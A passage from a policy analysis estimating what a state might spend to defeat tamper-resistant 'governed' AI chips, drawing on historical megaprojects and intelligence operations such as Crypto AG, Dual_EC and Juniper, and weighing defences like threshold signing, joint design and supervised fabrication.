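The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). That is $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $33 billion today, because American consumer prices have risen by roughly half since 2008. Spending peaked at 0.4 percent of national output, and the workforce peaked at about 130,000 people in 1944. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, about three and a half years after President Roosevelt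 gave tentative approval.

The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The final cost was some fifteen times larger, over a somewhat longer period. Engineers did not know which method of producing bomb fuel would work, so the government paid for both uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge and plutonium production at Hanford. A state attacking a chip could likewise fund several methods at once, at a cost no ordinary company would accept.

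Most of the money went into those plants. *Atomic Audit* (Schwartz et al., 1998) puts the cost of the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, at about $74 million, or four percent of the total to the end of 1945. Four percent of $33 billion is $1.3 billion, close to RAND's top level. In the commercial rule, the spending on Los Alamos resembles F, the fixed cost of a first break, and the spending on the plants resembles the cost of repeating that break across a fleet.

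Apollo was larger. The Congressional Research Service puts its cost from 1960 to 1973 at $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars, which is about $147 billion now. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion for the same years, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The Planetary Society counts about a third more spending, which explains part of the gap. The rest comes from adjusting for inflation with a NASA index of aerospace project costs, which has risen much faster than consumer prices. Estimates in today's money can therefore differ by a factor of two, even for one of the best-documented programmes in history.

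Measuring spending as a share of GDP avoids having to choose a price index. Apollo also peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, which today would be about $120 billion a year for the United States and roughly $80 billion for China. The same share of a $500 billion economy is $2 billion a year, so a mid-sized state can exceed the budget in RAND's top level if it values the technology enough.

Apollo's workforce grew almost as fast as its budget. Contractors had 36,500 people on the programme in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* puts the peak at about 433,000 people across industry, universities and the agency's centres. The first landing came in July 1969, eight years after Congress decided to fund the programme.

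### What espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme

The Soviet Union started its full-scale bomb programme in August 1945 and tested a bomb four years later. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given it a detailed description of the American plutonium design, and the first Soviet device was essentially a copy. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history, David Holloway judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. On that estimate, the espionage saved two or three years at most.

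It saved so little because the slowest part of the work was industrial. The Soviet Union lacked uranium, and even with a good drawing of the bomb it had to open mines, build reactors and learn to separate plutonium. Holloway cites a 1950 CIA estimate that 330,000 to 460,000 people worked on the programme, most of them miners. Nobody has a reliable figure for the programme's total cost, in money or as a share of output, because planners set the prices and prisoners did much of the labour.

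The owner of a governed chip already has the finished hardware, so a stolen design or signing key could remove most of the remaining work. The Soviet case is therefore weak evidence that a leak would save a state only a few years.

### Project Azorian

The closest precedent for a costly, one-off covert operation is Project Azorian, in which the CIA tried to raise a Soviet submarine, the K-129, from nearly 17,000 feet down in the Pacific. The deepest previous salvage of a ship was from 245 feet (Robarge, 2012, *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print*). The agency built a ship for the purpose, the *Glomar Explorer*, and the businessman Howard Hughes lent his name to a cover story about mining the seabed.

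Estimates of the cost vary by a factor of three. ADST (2016), an association that records diplomats' memories, published an oral history by William McAfee, who handled the project at the State Department. He recalled that it began as a $28 million research programme and that officials approved it step by step until it reached $300 million to $400 million. He thought more people would have asked questions had they seen that price at the start. Minutes in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* show officials using a figure of $250 million in January 1975. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, cites estimates of up to $500 million, and ADST's own introduction gives $800 million. The estimates range from about $1.7 billion to $5.4 billion at 2026 prices, but even the highest was only about 0.05 percent of one year's American output.

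The CIA had to fight for the money. By late 1972 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the deputy secretary of defence and the heads of the navy and of defence intelligence all opposed the project, partly because of its cost. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, appealed directly to Henry Kissinger and President Nixon. The case for the project was also incomplete. Colby explained to Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the United States Intelligence Board* that the board had assumed the recovery would succeed when it assessed the submarine's value. In the notation used earlier, the board estimated B but not the chance of obtaining it.

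In August 1974 two of the arms gripping the submarine snapped, and much of the submarine fell back to the seabed, including the missile the CIA wanted and possibly the cipher equipment. The arms were made of very strong steel that turned brittle in the cold. The CIA recovered two nuclear torpedoes and some other equipment, but Robarge agrees with the project's historians that the project failed in its primary mission.

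Officials then debated a second attempt. William Clements, the deputy secretary of defence, said that the expected gain could not justify a new request for $250 million. But the government had already spent most of the money, and finishing would take only another $25 million to $30 million, so Clements voted to continue. The same reasoning weakens any defence that depends on total cost. If a state has already spent $900 million on the $1 billion break in the worked example, it will compare the remaining $100 million with the whole prize. A state that underestimates the cost can therefore end up paying for a break that it would have refused at the full price.

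The project ended because of publicity rather than cost. The *Los Angeles Times* ran a garbled account in February 1975, and in March the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the full story. A Soviet tug then took up position over the wreck. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger advised President Ford that the Soviets clearly would not allow a second mission without interference, and Ford ended the project in June.

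The secret lasted more than five years, although Soviet ships watched the *Glomar Explorer* at work. Moscow received a tip but evidently did not act on it, because such a salvage seemed technically impossible. A defender who is sure that a chip is unbreakable could dismiss a warning for the same reason.

### Soviet computers and Chinese chips

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to base their mainframes on IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. The first copies went into production around 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. In *Chip War* (2022), Chris Miller describes how Soviet agencies also collected Western chips and chipmaking machines, and argues that copying kept the industry permanently behind. Engineers can work out a chip's circuit by examining it, but they learn little about how to manufacture it reliably in large numbers. No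 reliable totals exist for the money or staff involved, though a programme that equipped a whole bloc with mainframes surely cost more than $1 billion in today's money.

China has been far more open about its spending. Its main state chip fund, often called the Big Fund, raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to company records reported by Reuters. The three rounds total about $95 billion, or half a percent of one year's Chinese output, spread over more than a decade. This is capital committed to the whole chip industry, and it excludes tax relief and local subsidies.

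The results have been uneven, and the weak point is lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. China also trails in older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). It makes five a year, while ASML makes 130, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. By July, China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced DUV type, for limited commercial use, according to Li (2026) in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. The flagship Chinese model depends on lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, citing the *Financial Times*.

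Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV lithography machine in Shenzhen. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. It had produced none by August 2026, according to James. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, confirmed in October that China was developing the technology.

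That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, also showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, compared with several hundred watts in ASML's commercial machines. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the company says 90 percent of the parts are Chinese and mass production is three to five years away.

There are reasons to doubt such announcements. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Kim Hyung-joon, a materials scientist whom Jo interviewed, said that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that prototypes attract funding. Ahn Jin-ho, another specialist, recalled the excitement over an earlier Chinese DUV machine but had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

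### Which programmes exceeded $1 billion

The table compares these programmes with RAND's top level. The 2026 prices are rough conversions, and a dash means no reliable figure is public.

| Programme | Cost at the time | At 2026 prices | Share of national output | Peak staff | Result | Above $1 billion today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | $33 billion | 0.4% in peak year | 130,000 | Bomb in 1945 | Yes |
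| Soviet bomb, 1945–49 | – | – | – | 330,000–460,000 (1950) | Bomb in 1949 | Almost certainly |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $19.4–25.8 billion | $147–309 billion | 0.4% in peak year | 433,000 | Landing in 1969 | Yes |
| Project Azorian, about 1969–75 | $0.25–0.8 billion | $1.7–5.4 billion | 0.02–0.05% of one year, in total | – | Partial recovery | Yes |
| Soviet copies of Western computers, from the late 1960s | – | – | – | – | Working copies, years late | Almost certainly |
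| China's Big Fund, from 2014 | $95 billion | About the same | 0.5% of one year, in total | – | Uneven progress | Yes |
| China's EUV machine | – | – | – | – | Prototype, no chips by August 2026 | Probably |

Every programme with a known cost exceeded $1 billion in today's money, including Azorian, a single covert operation. But most of the others were whole national efforts, which RAND's scale was not designed to measure.

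Private spending on AI is larger still. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). At that rate, they would match the cost of the Manhattan Project in a little over two weeks. Companies expect to earn this money back, and a government cannot simply redirect it, but given spending on this scale, it is hard to argue that a large state that regards AI as vital could not afford $10 billion.

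### Time, skill, yield and secrecy

The Manhattan Project had the money to build factories in parallel, but the bomb still took more than three years, and Apollo took eight years with almost unlimited support. Delay matters a great deal for AI chips because they lose value quickly. At the late-November rents given earlier, an hour on an H100 cost about 27 percent as much as an hour on a B300. A state that needed four years to break a chip might end up with hardware worth about that fraction of the newest chips, so a design that only slows an attacker down still provides some protection.

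Tacit skill, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, is also hard to buy. Libya bought centrifuge designs and parts from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but had not enriched a significant amount of uranium by the time it gave up its programme in 2003. The usual solution is to hire people who already have the skill, as the Shenzhen project reportedly did. The specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as the highest-priority threat to AI know-how, partly because employees reveal information in ordinary conversation. A designer should therefore expect some of the chip maker's engineers to be working for the attacker.

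Yield is the share of attempts that produce something usable. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, double the share a year earlier. An attack on governed chips would also have a yield, because cutting into a chip or its enclosure can ruin the chip. If a share y of the chips survives, each usable one costs (F/n + m)/y. In the worked example, unlocking 100,000 chips costs $20,000 each when all of them survive. With a yield of 40 percent, the cost rises to $50,000 per usable chip, and the owner is left with 60,000 ruined chips. That would deter nearly any company. If the strategic value fell in proportion, from $30 billion to $12 billion, the state would still gain far more than it spent.

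Programmes become harder to keep secret as they grow. Congress funded the Manhattan Project with nearly all its members unaware of it, but Soviet spies still infiltrated it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a secret break would take hundreds of specialists and an open one thousands, which roughly agrees with RAND's figure of 1,000. A government that wants to keep its programme secret therefore cannot spend on the scale of Apollo, because it would have to recruit far more people than it could trust.

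### The programmes that failed or never began

People mostly remember the strategic megaprojects that succeeded, but others failed. The Soviet Union tried to land people on the Moon, but all four test flights of its N1 rocket failed between 1969 and 1972. Iraq spent billions of dollars on a secret nuclear programme and had no bomb by 1991. The Wuhan chip company Hongxin announced a factory worth about 128 billion yuan and collapsed in 2021 without producing a chip.

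The United States spent $118 billion in 2008 dollars on energy technology research over the 35 years after the oil shocks of the 1970s. That is more than Apollo cost, by the Congressional Research Service's figures, yet most observers consider the energy research less successful. The Service attributes this partly to Apollo having one clear aim and the government as its only customer, while the energy programmes also had to satisfy private buyers and meet environmental standards. Breaking a chip resembles Apollo in this respect, because the aim is easy to state and test, and the state would use the result itself.

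Most governments never tried anything on this scale. About thirty have pursued nuclear weapons, by common counts, and ten have built them. The sums in the table therefore indicate what a state spends once it has decided that a technology is vital, not how likely it is to decide that about compute.

The bias may run the other way for covert operations. Azorian is famous because it leaked. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If cheap, successful operations stay secret more often than expensive failures do, the public record overstates what a break costs.

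### A range for a serious state effort

A capable state that has made breaking governed chips a priority could plausibly spend about $1 billion to $50 billion over several years. RAND's top level, the cost of Los Alamos and the estimates for Azorian all fall between $1 billion and about $5 billion, a reasonable range for a secret effort to find a first break. The $50 billion upper end is one and a half times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, and would suit a state that wanted to unlock a very large fleet and no longer cared much about secrecy. Apollo shows that a rich state can spend more, but $50 billion is generous because an attacker who already owns the chips needs no mines, reactors or rockets.

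In the worked example, the first break costs $1 billion and unlocking each chip costs another $10,000. A state at the bottom of the range could pay for the first break but would have no money left to unlock the fleet. With $5 billion it could unlock 400,000 chips, and with $50 billion about 4.9 million.

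## How intelligence agencies get around secure hardware

Those totals assume that the state opens its chips one at a time. Intelligence agencies have often found cheaper methods, such as building weaknesses into devices before sale, tampering with equipment during delivery, and stealing the keys that devices relied on. Most of the known cases involve communications equipment, because the agencies wanted to read messages, but a governed chip has many of the same weak points.

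### Weaknesses in the design

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. *'The intelligence coup of the century'* (Miller, 2020) reported that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 for about $5.75 million, or roughly $50 million at today's prices. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications for the United States, had designed the inner workings of a new electronic model in 1967. The rigged machines produced output that looked random but contained patterns the NSA could find. Friendly governments received a secure version. At times in the 1980s, Crypto's machines accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. German intelligence left the operation in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued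 it until 2018.

Swiss officials heard about the operation early but could not prove it. *Fall Crypto AG* (GPDel, 2020), the report of an inquiry by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation, states that the company's former head of research told the federal police in 1977 that foreign agencies owned the company and were weakening the machines it exported. It took army specialists until 1982 to obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. A year later they reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuit did not match the user documentation. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who did not know that the machines were rigged. The Swiss police later questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two of them could describe any alleged manipulation.

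Full confirmation came in 2020, when journalists obtained an internal CIA history. GPDel judged the document authentic but found mistakes in its details about Switzerland, and the public has seen only excerpts. More countries exploited the weakness than its inventors intended. From 1993, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service collected technical information so that it could break the same machines, and according to the CIA history, as many as five or six countries read the messages.

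The Dual_EC case involved a public standard instead of a company. Dual_EC is a random number generator, a program that supplies the unpredictable numbers from which a device makes its keys. The NSA designed it, and NIST, the American standards agency, adopted it in 2006. It uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. From a secret number s, the generator takes its output from the point sQ and its next secret from the point sP. The danger is that whoever chose the points may know a number d for which P = dQ. Since

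d·(sQ) = s·(dQ) = sP

that person can turn one output into the next secret and predict everything that follows. For anyone else, finding d is as hard as breaking elliptic-curve cryptography in general.

Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out in 2007 that the Dual_EC random number generator could contain a backdoor. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered the backdoor. NIST then advised against using the generator and later removed it from the standard. According to Tom's Hardware's *Juniper Backdoor Only Possible Because Of NSA's Own 'Dual EC' Backdoor*, the NSA had also paid the security company RSA $10 million to adopt Dual_EC in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

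The NSA has never admitted planting the flaw. Its research director, Michael Wertheimer, called the failure to drop Dual_EC after 2007 "regrettable". The mathematician Peter Woit observes in the blog post *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* that this doesn't explain how the agency chose P and Q, a question on which it refused to cooperate with NIST. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knew d, but the leaked documents and the agency's silence about the points make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

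Another attacker later exploited the same design. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual_EC to its firewalls in 2008 with its own point Q. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the attack in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*. In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. Anyone who knew the matching d could then decrypt private connections to the firewalls. Juniper distributed the altered code in its official releases for more than three years, until it found the change during an internal code review in December 2015.

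Customers could not have discovered the change by testing, because the output looked as random as before. Juniper had said that a second generator would scramble the output of Dual_EC, but a programming error kept the second generator from running. The laboratory that certified the product missed the error.

People still disagree about who was responsible and how much Dual_EC mattered. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a nation-state hacking unit and denied that Dual_EC had caused or aided the intrusion. But *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that Juniper told members of Congress that a foreign government had converted a mechanism first created by the NSA. CyberScoop reports that investigators suspected hackers backed by the Chinese government, but nobody has publicly confirmed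 this. Juniper may be right that Dual_EC did not help the intruder get in, but it made adding a back door much easier. Checkoway and colleagues point out that adding one to a product without Dual_EC usually takes extensive changes that reviewers are more likely to notice.

### Tampering before delivery

Between 1976 and 1984, Soviet agents bugged sixteen IBM typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The bugs recorded what staff typed and transmitted it by radio, so encrypting the finished message gave no protection. Sharon Maneki tells the story in *Learning from the Enemy* (2012), a history published by the NSA. Routine inspections missed the bugs for years. After an allied government found a bug in its own equipment and warned Washington, the NSA shipped the embassy's electrical office equipment home and X-rayed it. Investigators thought Soviet agents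 had probably reached the typewriters at customs. They never established how much the Soviet Union had learned.

The NSA has used deliveries in a similar way. A 2010 NSA document, leaked by Snowden and published in Glenn Greenwald's *No Place to Hide* (2014), describes agency staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installing surveillance implants, repacking the boxes and sending them on. One photograph shows staff opening a Cisco carton. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. The public does not know how many shipments the agency altered or over what period.

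Israel went further than intercepting a delivery when it attacked Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group and political party, through its pagers and hand-held radios. Thousands of the pagers exploded on 17 September 2024 and the radios exploded the next day, killing about 40 people, including children, and injuring about 3,000. Two months later, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged approving the pager operation. The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, which said that a firm registered in Budapest had made them under licence. The Hungarian government said that the firm had no factory in the country. Hezbollah had distributed the pagers several months earlier and, according to Reuters, had checked them with security scanners and found nothing. Accounts differ over whether Israel acted when it did because Hezbollah members had become suspicious.

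### Stolen keys

Some agencies obtained a device's keys instead of attacking the device itself. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling the navy's cipher keys to the Soviet Union in late 1967, and later recruited a friend, his brother and his son. Soviet analysts could use the keys to read a great deal of naval traffic because they also understood the cipher machines, some of which North Korea had captured with the spy ship *Pueblo* in January 1968. Historians still debate whether Walker's offer prompted the capture. A KGB defector claimed that the Soviet Union had decoded more than a million messages. The ring lasted until 1985, after Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI. By the usual dates it operated for about seventeen years, although Anderson (2020), in the textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*, says over 20.

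Gemalto was the world's largest maker of SIM cards, the chips that identify a phone to its network. In February 2015 *The Intercept* reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had broken into the company's network in 2010 and stolen SIM keys in bulk, partly by intercepting them on their way to mobile operators. After investigating for less than a week, Gemalto agreed that the two agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011, but said they had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. Outside experts doubted that the company could have established so much so quickly about a five-year-old intrusion.

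RSA also made SecurID, a small device that displays a changing code for logging in. Each device computed its codes from a secret number called a seed, and RSA kept copies of the seeds. In March 2011 RSA announced that intruders had stolen information about SecurID, but did not at first say what. It had noticed the intruders while they were still active, so this breach was much shorter than the others. In June, after an attempted attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin that used the stolen information, RSA offered to replace customers' devices. About 40 million were in use. The head of the NSA later blamed China, which denied involvement. Former RSA executives confirmed in 2021 that the intruders had taken seeds, which they could do without opening any devices.

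RSA and Juniper found the intrusions into their own systems, and outside cryptographers spotted the weakness in Dual_EC. The other cases were exposed by leaks, tips or, in Lebanon, the attack itself. Undiscovered operations may have lasted even longer.

### The same stages in a governed chip

A governed chip passes through six stages at which an attacker could do similar damage. One is provisioning, when the manufacturer loads each chip with its own secret keys. The chip uses these keys to sign attestations, which are statements about its identity, state or workload.

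| Stage | What an attacker could gain | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A hidden way around the controls on every chip | Crypto AG, Dual_EC |
| Fabrication | Chips that differ from the approved design | Lebanese pagers |
| Provisioning | Copies of keys that can forge attestations | Gemalto |
| Shipping | Time alone with the chips before anyone registers them | Embassy typewriters, NSA interceptions |
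| Firmware signing | An official update that weakens every chip | Juniper |
| Licence authority | Valid operating licences for any chip | Walker, RSA SecurID |

Chip design and fabrication involve many companies. Levine (2020), in *The Die is Cast*, notes that one semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers. Designers buy ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms and often have no trusted copy to compare them with. Standard tests can find changes to a chip's known functions, but they are poor at finding extra circuits that stay inactive until an attacker triggers them. Fully comparing a chip with its approved design means taking it apart, which destroys it. Levine concludes that no method can establish for certain whether somebody has tampered with a chip. Software updates can't remove a malicious circuit, so the owner has to replace the chip.

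These precedents apply to different kinds of attacker. The owners of Crypto AG and the makers of the Lebanese pagers sold rigged equipment to their victims. A state that hosts a chip designer or factory is in a similar position. It could exempt its own chips from the rules, or secretly gain control of chips it exports. A state that imports governed chips and wants to free them from the rules has no such access. It would have to penetrate a foreign company or recruit an insider, so Juniper, RSA and Walker are better guides to what it might do.

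The Juniper breach is an especially close parallel. A governed chip would contain a public key for checking whether an operating licence is genuine. An intruder who replaced that key in an official firmware update could issue licences to every chip that installed the update, and the licensing system would appear to work normally.

### The cheapest route sets the cost

An attacker needs only one way in. Number the possible routes 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with its own fixed cost F and marginal cost m. For n chips, the cost to break the whole system is then

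C(n) = min over all routes i of (Fᵢ + n·mᵢ)

In the worked example, physically unlocking 100,000 chips costs $2 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that corrupting a firmware update would cost $400 million, and that each attempt to steal the licence key costs $75 million and has an even chance of success, so the expected cost of getting the key is $150 million. The cost to break is the cost of the cheapest route, $150 million, and doubling the strength of the enclosure does not change it. Better protection for the licence key raises it, but only to $400 million, at which point the attacker would switch to the firmware update. A stronger enclosure matters only once every other route costs more than $2 billion.

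Stealing the licence key is a class break, so it costs no more for a large fleet than for a small one, whereas the cost of physical work grows with the number of chips. States with large fleets therefore have the strongest reason to attack the design, the firmware or the keys.

Historical prices suggest that such routes can be cheap. Crypto AG cost its buyers about $50 million in today's money, and the Soviet Union paid Walker roughly $1 million over the life of his spy ring. Both sums are far below the $1 billion that RAND allows for a top-level operation, though neither includes the cost of collecting and reading the messages.

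When an enclosure is too strong to break, attackers can look for another way in. Anderson gives the example of the IBM 4758, a security module that banks used to protect customers' PINs. It had the American government's highest rating for physical security at the time. Anderson and his students tried hard to break into it from 2000 to 2005 and never got through the hardware, but they found flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it. A programmer with access to the host computer could send a series of permitted commands that made the module reveal PINs or keys.

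A defender can make an attack more expensive by ensuring that it requires several steps. If the attacker must corrupt two separately protected parts, the attack costs as much as both tasks combined. Most of the defences proposed for governed chips work this way, but a state taking part in the scheme may already have completed one of the steps.

### Signing that needs several parties

The usual way to protect a signing key is to split control of it among *N* parties and require at least *k* of them to cooperate to sign a licence or update. With five parties and a threshold of three, an outside attacker has to corrupt three of them. But an attacker that is one of the five needs only two more, and an alliance that holds three shares can sign without stealing anything. In general, an attacker that already holds *a* shares needs *k* − *a* more.

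Raising the threshold reduces this danger but makes obstruction easier, because any N − k + 1 parties can prevent a signature. If all five have to sign, each has a veto. Vetoing a firmware update may only delay it, but operating licences expire, so one government could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign renewals. A high threshold therefore suits updates better than licences.

Split control can also fail because people find it inconvenient. Anderson describes bank managers who each held part of a key but gave both parts to the maintenance engineer. In another case, a dishonest engineer got managers to type their parts into a laptop that recorded every keystroke. Governments would presumably be more careful, but their officials could still approve a document or an update without checking it properly. Juniper's customers received malicious code through the company's normal release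 process, and extra signatures would not have helped if nobody had examined the change.

### Open and jointly written designs

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival states could trust the same chip. They doubt that ordinary commercial designs would be secure enough, because manufacturers rush products to market and plan for weaker attackers. They suggest opening the design to expert review or, for more suspicious governments, developing a new one together. The participants would have to justify every choice, which would make it harder to hide a weakness.

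Dual_EC is good evidence both for and against this. The standard was public, and outside cryptographers found the danger within about a year, but it stayed in force for years afterwards and companies kept using it. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed the failure in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) and recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be able to reject the NSA's advice. A rule requiring an explanation for P and Q would probably have stopped Dual_EC if somebody had had the authority to enforce it.

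Open review works best for firmware and the logical design of a chip, where experts can sometimes prove mathematically that a component does what its specification requires. Aarne and Petrie consider physical protection a much less established science, so a state that helps design the enclosure might be able to include a flaw that others miss. Even if the design is sound, the factory may not have followed it.

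### Duplicate parts from rival blocs

If two blocs cannot agree on one trusted part, each could supply its own. Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme in which everything would pass through two security processors, one designed and made by each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Nested enclosures could be split between the blocs in the same way. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the two would not collude. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost need not be prohibitive, for instance if security rose from 5 to 10 percent of a chip's cost.

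An outsider would have to spend C₁ + C₂ to corrupt both processors, but the first bloc would spend only C₂ because it already controls its own. Duplicate processors therefore still protect each bloc from the other, but less than they protect against outsiders. Both processors would also follow the same specification, so a mistake in it could affect both. The circuit that compares their outputs is another weak point, and both blocs would have to trust the enclosure around it.

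Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would then have good reason to make them strong. They would not have the blocs build each other's security processors, because a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism could let the builder restrict its rival's chips unexpectedly.

### Supervised production and random assignment

Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, background checks and inspectors from every major bloc to catch tampering in the factory. Where possible, each machine would make only the approved design unless an international representative authorised a change. Independent laboratories would test every security processor and examine a small random sample of finished devices in much more detail. Sealed packaging would protect shipments between sites. Penetration testers, including intelligence agencies, would regularly try to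 defeat the safeguards as a whole and earn rewards for succeeding.

Customers would receive a random selection of devices, so that an attacker could not direct a rigged batch to its own data centres. Suppose a state buys 5 percent of all chips and wants 10,000 rigged ones. It would have to rig about 200,000, and each additional one increases the chance that an inspector finds the scheme. Random assignment protects less against a state that buys half of all production, which would have to rig only 20,000. It does nothing against a flaw in the approved design, since every chip would have it.

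Aarne and Petrie judge that an attacker would find it extremely difficult to get past all these measures, even for a small number of chips. That seems reasonable for tampering in a supervised factory. But supervision cannot protect a signing key stored elsewhere, and it comes too late for chips already in use.

### When the attacker helped to write the design

A state that joins the scheme knows the specification in detail, supplies some of the inspectors and may hold part of the signing key, so secrecy would not hide the defences from it. Aarne and Petrie therefore want the oversight procedures to be public, so that independent researchers can look for mistakes that the participating states might otherwise find and keep to themselves.

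Excluding a rival from the design leaves it with little reason to trust the result. The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines because they suspected its ties to the West. GPDel similarly concluded that the Swiss government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers. It believed that Swiss authorities had always received secure machines from Crypto AG, partly because they could check the machines and influence their design. If major powers took the same view of AI chips, none of them would accept a governed chip that a rival had designed alone.

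Joint design and supervision can make it harder to compromise the chips through factories, firmware and keys. But the owner would still have the chips in its own buildings, so if those measures work well, the easiest remaining method may be to open the chips.

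## Whether any finite cost of breaking a chip can be enough

A state that opens its chips one at a time pays for every chip, so a designer can work out how expensive each opening must be before the state gives up. In the worked example, the state has 100,000 chips, the first break costs $1 billion, and the state is willing to pay $30 billion. The attack is a bad bargain if F + n·m > W, which means

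m > (W − F) / n

With these figures, the marginal cost m has to exceed $290,000 per chip, which is 29 times the $10,000 assumed in the example. Leading accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so getting past the protection would have to cost several times as much as buying the chip. The table gives the threshold for other valuations, with the same fleet and fixed cost.

| Value of the fleet's compute to the attacker | Marginal cost needed per chip |
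|---|---|
| $1.4 billion (a year's rent at $2 an hour) | $4,000 |
| $3 billion | $20,000 |
| $7.6 billion (a year's rent at the B300's late-November price) | $66,000 |
| $30 billion | $290,000 |
| $300 billion | $2.99 million |

A higher fixed cost could have the same effect, but if m stayed at $10,000, F would have to exceed $29 billion, nearly the cost of the Manhattan Project. The threshold for m also rises if the state needs fewer chips. If 20,000 were enough for the same strategic result, m would have to exceed $1.45 million.

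*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with it. Since every budget is finite, some finite cost of breaking a chip would always be enough. The difficulty is building protection that strong at a price chip owners will accept.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) guess that owners would tolerate a 1 to 2 percent increase in the cost of a data centre under normal conditions, and 20 percent if leaders strongly supported the scheme. If a chip and its share of the data centre cost $50,000, even a 20 percent increase gives the defender $10,000 to spend per chip, and each dollar of protection has to cost the attacker $29. Cryptographers routinely do much better than that, because a slightly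 longer key can multiply an attacker's work enormously, but Petrie and Aarne consider physical security more favourable to the attacker than cryptography.

### Tampering only has to be the worse option

The $290,000 threshold assumes that the state has no other way to get the compute. If it could get smuggled compute for $10 billion, as in the earlier example, m would have to exceed only $90,000. If it could buy 100,000 unrestricted chips at $50,000 each, the threshold would fall to $40,000, less than the price of a chip. These lower thresholds don't help the defender much, because the governed chips stay locked only while the state gets its compute elsewhere.

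Some alternatives also take longer than tampering or are harder to hide. Let C be the cost of an option and V the value of its compute when it arrives. The state prefers the alternative if

C(tampering) > C(alternative) + V(tampering) − V(alternative)

Suppose the smuggled chips would arrive a year later, when the state would value them at $24 billion instead of $30 billion. Tampering would then have to cost more than $16 billion, which puts the threshold for m at $150,000. If the state also expected to lose a further $8 billion in sanctions because other governments were more likely to notice the smuggling, the threshold would rise to $230,000. Once an alternative costs more than its compute is worth, the state has no reason to use it, and the threshold returns to $290,000.

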